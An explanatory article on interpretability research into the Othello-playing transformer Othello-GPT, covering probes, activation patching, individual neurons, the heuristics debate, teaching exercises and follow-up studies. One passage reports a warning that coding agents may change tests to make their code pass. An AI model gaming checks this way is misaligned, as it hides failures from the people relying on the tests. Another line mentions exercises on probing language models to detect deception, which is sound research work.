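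The part of the computation that Nanda and colleagues explained best is how the model identifies empty squares. This depends only on which squares have been played, so a head only has to carry the earlier moves to the current position. They first checked this in the weights by taking the vector for each move, passing it through the matrices that determine what a first-layer head writes, and comparing the result with the probe's blank direction for that square. The average cosine similarity over the 60 squares was −0.862, so playing on a square makes the head write nearly the opposite of "blank".

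The probe's accuracy at telling empty squares from filled ones, measured on the activations, rose from 76.8% before the first attention layer to 98.9% after it and before the first MLP.

To find which heads signalled that A4 was filled, they compared partial games that included a move there with versions in which another move replaced it. The heads involved depended on who had played on A4, because some heads attend only to one player's moves. The weights and the activations therefore support the same explanation. This circuit doesn't explain how the model works out whose disc is on a filled square, which is much harder.

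### Neuron L5N1393

The name means neuron 1,393 in layer 5, counted from 0, so it belongs to the sixth layer's MLP. Nanda found it before he had a probe, while looking for two similar games to compare by activation patching. Changing an early move would usually change everything after it, so he took the first 30 moves of a game and changed only the last one, from H0 to G0. With H0, C0 was a legal reply, and with G0 it wasn't. (G0 is on a diagonal with E2, so playing there probably flipped E2 and broke the line from C0.)

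The H0 game was the "clean" run and the G0 game the "corrupted" one. Nanda copied activations from one to the other and measured how far the logit for C0 moved:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean logit. He started with whole layers and found that the first, sixth and seventh MLPs mattered most. He then compared each neuron's direct contribution to the C0 logit in the two runs, and only about ten neurons seemed important.

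He also patched single neurons, choosing those whose activations differed most between the runs. Copying their corrupted values into the clean run had little effect, so none of them was necessary on its own. But copying the clean value of L5N1393 into the corrupted run restored 75% of the difference. Both results are possible if the model has backups, because other neurons can compensate when one is corrupted, and one clean neuron can still be enough to restore most of the difference.

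The 75% was also much more than the neuron's direct contribution to the logit. Part of the rest came from the last MLP, where one neuron strongly lowered the C0 logit in both original runs but lowered it much less after the patch. Nanda guessed that this was a side effect of dropout and did not pursue it.

To find out what L5N1393 responds to, he ranked about 3,000 positions from 50 games by its activation and looked at the top 30. Some had black on D1 and white on E2, and others had the reverse. The neuron tended to fire on every other move, on odd moves in some games and even moves in others. Flipping the sign of the board on alternate moves showed that D1 always belonged to the opponent and E2 to the player about to move.

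A few other neurons also made more sense on the flipped boards. Nanda then wrote in his notes that linear probes might fail because the game is turn-based and the distinction between black and white doesn't matter to the model. He skipped further checks on the neuron and trained a probe straight away. He first thought of the labels as "next" and "previous" player, and Olah later suggested "mine" and "theirs".

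He also used the finished probe to study the neuron. Comparing the neuron's input weights with the probe's directions gave him the full pattern, "C0 blank, D1 theirs, E2 mine". The neuron raises the C0 logit, which makes sense because C0 is a legal move in that pattern. But the probe's directions accounted for only 64% of the neuron's input, so it may respond to other things too. It also slightly raises the logit for D1, which can't be a legal move when there is a disc on it.

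Nanda tested this interpretation with a histogram of the neuron's activations, separating positions that fit the pattern from those that didn't. Almost all the high activations came from positions that fit. But many positions that fit had negative activations, so the pattern is necessary but not sufficient for strong firing. He suggested refining the interpretation by comparing the highest and lowest activations among the positions that fit, and then ablating the neuron (replacing its activation with a constant).

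Singh and colleagues ran ablations like this on a larger scale. They described neurons with small decision trees, which predict an activation from a few yes-or-no questions about the board, and got a good fit for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the same layer. For each square, they then zeroed the neurons that matched one three-square pattern. Across all squares except those around the centre, the move's probability fell by an average of 6.2 percentage points when that pattern made it legal, and by 3.1 points when a different pattern did. This shows that the neurons support the moves their patterns describe. But the probability fell below a hundredth of its original value in only 7.7% of cases, so other parts of the model must support the same moves.

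## Its value as a first project, and what later projects found

In September 2025, Nanda listed four techniques that newcomers should be able to code themselves: activation patching, linear probes, studying the inputs that most activate a neuron, and using sparse autoencoders (networks that split activations into many rarely active features). A learner who follows the Othello exercise as far as ablating neurons has practised the first three.

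The project also takes little time and computing power. Othello-GPT has about 25 million parameters, and Li and colleagues published the trained weights, so a learner only has to train the probes. Claims about neurons are easy to test too. *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* points out that a few lines of code can sort thousands of Othello boards by whether they contain a neuron's suspected feature, whereas for a language model someone may have to read the examples.

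The exercise is probably most valuable because it lets a learner repeat a published mistake and then correct it. The learner can train a colour probe, get about 75% accuracy and reach the same wrong conclusion as the original researchers, then overturn it by changing the labels. Doing this probably teaches more about the limits of probing than reading a warning would.

### Working fast

Nanda's 20 hours were a deliberate experiment in doing research quickly, and the write-up took much longer than the research. Most of the advice that came out of it is about choosing what to do next:

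- Ask narrow questions and answer them properly. Nanda thinks newcomers avoid projects that feel too small, such as explaining one neuron, but one neuron led him to the right labels.
- Try the crude test first. He couldn't think of a principled way to edit many games at once, so he reversed one coordinate in one position to see what happened.
- Move on when a line of work stops teaching you anything. Once the probe worked, he found it tempting to keep looking at more and more neurons.
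- Learn the game. He knew nothing about Othello beforehand, and playing it taught him, for instance, that the start and end of a game are unusual.

He also warned that he had no idea whether beginners should work this fast. Experienced researchers have a better sense of which checks they can skip, and anyone who skips some should do them later. He thought he had been "pretty lucky" with this project, and one success is weak evidence that a method works. A beginner can safely follow his example of asking narrow questions, but skipping checks is riskier.

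### What may not carry over to language models

Othello has one exact world model, the state of the board, and it is all the network needs to predict legal moves. It therefore makes sense for the network to devote about a quarter of its residual stream to it. A language model has to predict text about everything, and tricks that use less capacity may often be enough. For example, to continue a chess game, it could find where a piece stands by looking up its last mention. Nanda expects language models to form world models only when the improvement in prediction justifies the capacity they take up.

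The network may also be larger than its task needs, since even the one-layer models that Hazineh and colleagues trained play fairly well. A network of Othello-GPT's size can learn chess, which has a game tree nearly $10^{100}$ times larger. With this spare capacity, Othello-GPT can store many special rules that a language model might have to compress. Dropout adds redundant copies that modern language models may not have, and Nanda suggested retraining the network without dropout.

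Language models rarely come with exact labels, which is the hardest problem to get around. For example, Nanda has noted that a core difficulty with lie detectors is knowing how to test them.

Nanda had already raised most of these objections in his 2023 write-up. He saw two sensible ways to use a toy model. A researcher can start with a specific question about language models and build a toy model that represents it well, or pick one that resembles language models in general and learn as much as possible from it. He called Othello-GPT a bet on the second approach. He didn't expect to find its circuits in GPT-3, but he expected some principles to carry over, such as storing features as directions. Such a bet can fail, and he came to think that his earlier work on grokking, in which a small network suddenly starts to generalise late in training, wasn't very relevant to language models.

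His later views make Othello-GPT look less promising as a research topic. By September 2025 he thought completely reverse-engineering a model was "basically doomed", because models seem to have some understandable large-scale structure but also a very long tail of minor heuristics. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he described his team's move from ambitious reverse engineering to tasks they can test on today's models.

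The Othello exercise still fits Nanda's advice to newcomers, which is to spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, without worrying about novelty. It could be done in either stage. Probing, its main technique, has also held up well. Nanda was sceptical of probes before this project, but in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours he called himself "a big convert to probes".

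### Othello or ARENA's newer exercises

In early 2026, ARENA added a set of exercises on linear probes in language models. Learners first replicate work by Marks and Tegmark, who found a clean linear structure in a model's activations on true and false statements. They then replicate work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, on detecting deception, and try other kinds of probe. The new set is numbered 1.3.1 and the Othello set is still 1.5.3, so learners who take the course in order now meet probes on language models first. They don't have to follow that order, since the new set requires only the exercises on building a transformer.

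The new set is closer to what safety researchers want to do, but its results are harder to check. Even when simple statements are correctly labeled true or false, a probe that separates them might be detecting something correlated with truth, such as how familiar a statement sounds. In Othello, the learner can check for such a shortcut by comparing the probe's output with the true board and then editing the activations.

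Someone who has built a transformer but never trained a probe is probably better off starting with Othello. People who already know how probes fail, or who mainly want to work on deception, can go straight to language models. For a project of several months, Othello makes sense mostly when the researcher needs known answers, for example to test a new interpretability method.

By McDougall's criteria, a good exercise set combines theory with coding, needs little computing power and comes from an active area of research. The Othello set clearly meets the first two. The third is more doubtful, though people still work on Othello models. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026), for example, is a master's thesis on a six-by-six version.

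McDougall has also changed his advice on AI assistants. ARENA used to tell learners to do the exercises without them. He now leans towards using language models to get through the material faster and doing only the exercises that seem worthwhile, though he still sees some value in writing things like the matrix multiplications in attention by hand. He says coding agents write good first drafts but warns that they may later change the tests to make their code pass. For Othello, it seems sensible to let an assistant write the plots and square conversions. The labels and the edit are worth writing by hand, because mistakes there are easy to miss.

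### Wong's smaller board

Wong's first real interpretability project was the six-by-six replication mentioned earlier. The smaller board saves a lot of computation. On a board with $s$ squares per side, both the length of a game and the model width needed to store the board grow as $s^2$. The computation needed to run the model on a whole game has one term that grows as length times width squared and another that grows as length squared times width, so it grows as $s^6$. Going from eight squares per side to six reduces it to $(6/8)^6$, or about 18%, of the eight-by-eight amount.

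Wong trained the model on 2 million random games, and the probe was just over 98% accurate. It was about five percentage points better at recognising "theirs" than "mine", probably because the disc just played and the discs it captured must be theirs.

Wong then tried to explain how the model computes the board. The first idea was that it takes the previous board, adds the new disc and flips the captured ones. Linear probes could read both the previous board and the captures from the activations, but replaying a game this way would take 31 layers even on the smaller board.

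When the project was making little progress, Wong gave it a 16-hour limit and a much narrower question, how the model computes that a square is empty. Wong found one attention head in the third layer that deals mostly with the square D5. If someone has played there, the head attends to that move and writes "not empty". Otherwise it attends to the start of the game and writes "empty".

The sprint ended with plots that were hard to read. Wong had assumed that the vectors marking each move's place in the game kept their meaning through the layers, but they had lost it by the third layer. New probes for the latest move and for position made the pattern clear. One puzzle remains because, after the first layer's attention, the model already represents which squares are empty. Wong suggested removing the head to see whether anything changes, which would be a good small project for a learner.

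### A bag of heuristics?

Working out whose disc is on a filled square is much harder. In 2024, a team that Nanda mentored in MATS, a research training programme, proposed that Othello-GPT does this with a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules that each cover a small part of the board and are usually right.

*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a case study from the project, describes one such rule. If someone has played A4, and B4 and C4 aren't blank, the model shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is a reasonable guess, since a disc played at the end of a line of discs has often captured some of them. When the guess is wrong, later layers usually correct it.

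The team found stronger evidence in how the model picks legal moves. In Othello, 1,036 patterns make a move legal, each made up of an empty square, a run of opposing discs and one of the player's own discs. The team tested neurons on 60,000 boards and scored them by F1, which combines the share of true cases a neuron detects with the share of its detections that are correct (1 is perfect). They found 610 neurons that detected patterns for a single move with a score above 0.99. In the fifth to seventh layers, such neurons covered 75.2% of all patterns.

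Turning these neurons off in the fourth to seventh layers lowered the probability of the matching move only slightly, by 1.5% on average. In the last layer it raised the probability by 15%, so those neurons seem to make their matching moves less likely, perhaps to keep the legal moves equally likely. The team called this an interim report and couldn't rule out that the model also has one compact algorithm.

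The model can't replay the moves one by one, which is some reason to expect shortcuts. If it finishes each board in its fifth layer, it can't use the finished board for move 39 until the sixth, and by then the board for move 40 is finished too. The model therefore has to build each board from unfinished ones.

Maar's bachelor's thesis, written up in 2025 as *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, proposes that attention heads copy each disc's colour from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc. In one example, the model had the wrong colour for D3 at one move but corrected it at the next, apparently using a flip from three moves earlier. Over 64,000 games, this simplified copying, which Maar called a rough approximation, gave the same colour as the real attention layers for 81.8% of filled squares.

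The second half of the thesis tested whether single neurons compute captures. One neuron in the second layer seemed to respond when a new disc on F5, G6 or H7 captured a diagonal run ending at C2. Maar wrote out all rules of this kind and matched neurons to them. For each move, Maar then kept only the neurons whose rules applied and replaced every other neuron's activation with its average. If single neurons computed captures, the remaining neurons should still have flipped the right discs. They did no better than when Maar replaced all the neurons, except in later layers, where many neurons had been kept.

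Maar considered this mild evidence against the heuristics account, but the two projects conflict less than they seem to. Most of the 2024 team's evidence about neurons concerns legal moves, while Maar tested captures. Maar's test was also very strict. If rules are often wrong and others correct them, removing the others should break the computation even if the heuristics account is true. The result therefore counts mainly against a version of the account in which each capture has its own few neurons. Singh and colleagues fitted decision trees to neurons and found that they worked well for just under half of one layer, which also suggests something in between.

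A bug may also have gone unnoticed, as Maar had checked only one example thoroughly. Maar's lesson was to try a few randomly chosen rules by hand before building such a large experiment, which usefully balances Nanda's advice about speed.

### Late moves

If the model worked out legal moves only from the board state, it should finish computing the board state first. Nanda and colleagues checked this by finding the first layer at which their probe got all 64 squares right, and the first at which the model's top-scored moves were exactly the legal ones. From about move 30, the model often got the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the board, and this happened more often as the game went on. The trend remained when they required only 90% of the squares to be right, or only the squares that make the legal moves legal.

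Late in the game, most squares are full and an empty one is more likely to be legal, so a simpler rule may be enough to predict legal moves. But the model still uses its internal board, since editing it late in the game still works. Nanda and colleagues suggest that several circuits run side by side, or that the model makes an early prediction and uses the board to refine it. They couldn't tell whether the probe's accuracy drops late in the game because an exact board is no longer necessary or because it is hard to compute.

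### Other models and other rules

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello: GPT-2, Bart, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The table shows how often the models made illegal moves when they started without any language training. Each range runs from the best model to the worst.

| Random games used for training | Errors predicting one move (%) | Errors predicting two moves (%) |
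|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 35.6–73.6 | 71.2–88.2 |
| 20,000 | 23.7–37.8 | 63.1–77.1 |
| 200,000 | 13.6–21.2 | 43.6–48.6 |
| 2 million | 7.7–16.3 | 26.4–36.3 |
| All (about 24 million) | under 0.1 | 2.8–5.5 |

With enough games, every model learned to make legal moves, and training on language first often made the results worse. The two-move errors are odd because a legal first move leads to another ordinary position, so a model that almost never fails on one move should rarely fail on the next. The gap may have more to do with how the test generates moves than with planning, which is Yuan and Søgaard's explanation.

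Yuan and Søgaard also tested whether the models had learned similar features, by fitting a linear map from one model's activations to another's. The cosine similarities ranged from 69% to 97%, and they consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes, which seems too generous. The models they compared were trained on only 20,000 games and still made illegal moves about a quarter to a third of the time on random games. The models also received the same moves in the same order, which could make their activations similar even if they don't encode a board, and Yuan and Søgaard didn't edit the activations to check. The retest shows that many architectures can learn the game, but it is weaker evidence that they encode the board.

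Chawla and colleagues changed the rules instead, and trained each model on a mixture of two games. In one variant, only the two outermost discs of a captured line flip. In another, captured discs disappear, and a move is legal if it touches one of the player's own discs. In either variant, they could edit the model's internal board almost as well with a probe trained on ordinary Othello as with one trained on that variant.

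They also scrambled the move tokens to give the same game two vocabularies. The probe directions for the two vocabularies had a similarity of only 0.03, but a single rotation per layer raised it to 0.98. Random directions reached 0.68 after the same treatment, so the match is real. Because random directions can score that high, comparisons like Yuan and Søgaard's need a baseline.

Sharing a board creates a problem when the same moves lead to different positions under the two sets of rules. For the variant with fewer flips, the model has a small circuit in its fourth and fifth layers that detects which squares differ and selects the game. Before steering, about 48% of the probability the model put on moves legal in only one game went to ordinary Othello moves. Chawla and colleagues could raise this share to 68% or lower it to 1% by steering the circuit. A successful board edit therefore doesn't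 show which rules the model will apply to that board.

The model handled the variant with disappearing discs differently. Long sequences that are legal in both games almost never come from that variant, so the model settles on ordinary Othello early. On those sequences, the probe for the ordinary board was still about 99% accurate, while the probe for the variant's board fell to 67%. A learner who had trained only the ordinary probe would see no sign that the model had stopped tracking the variant's board.
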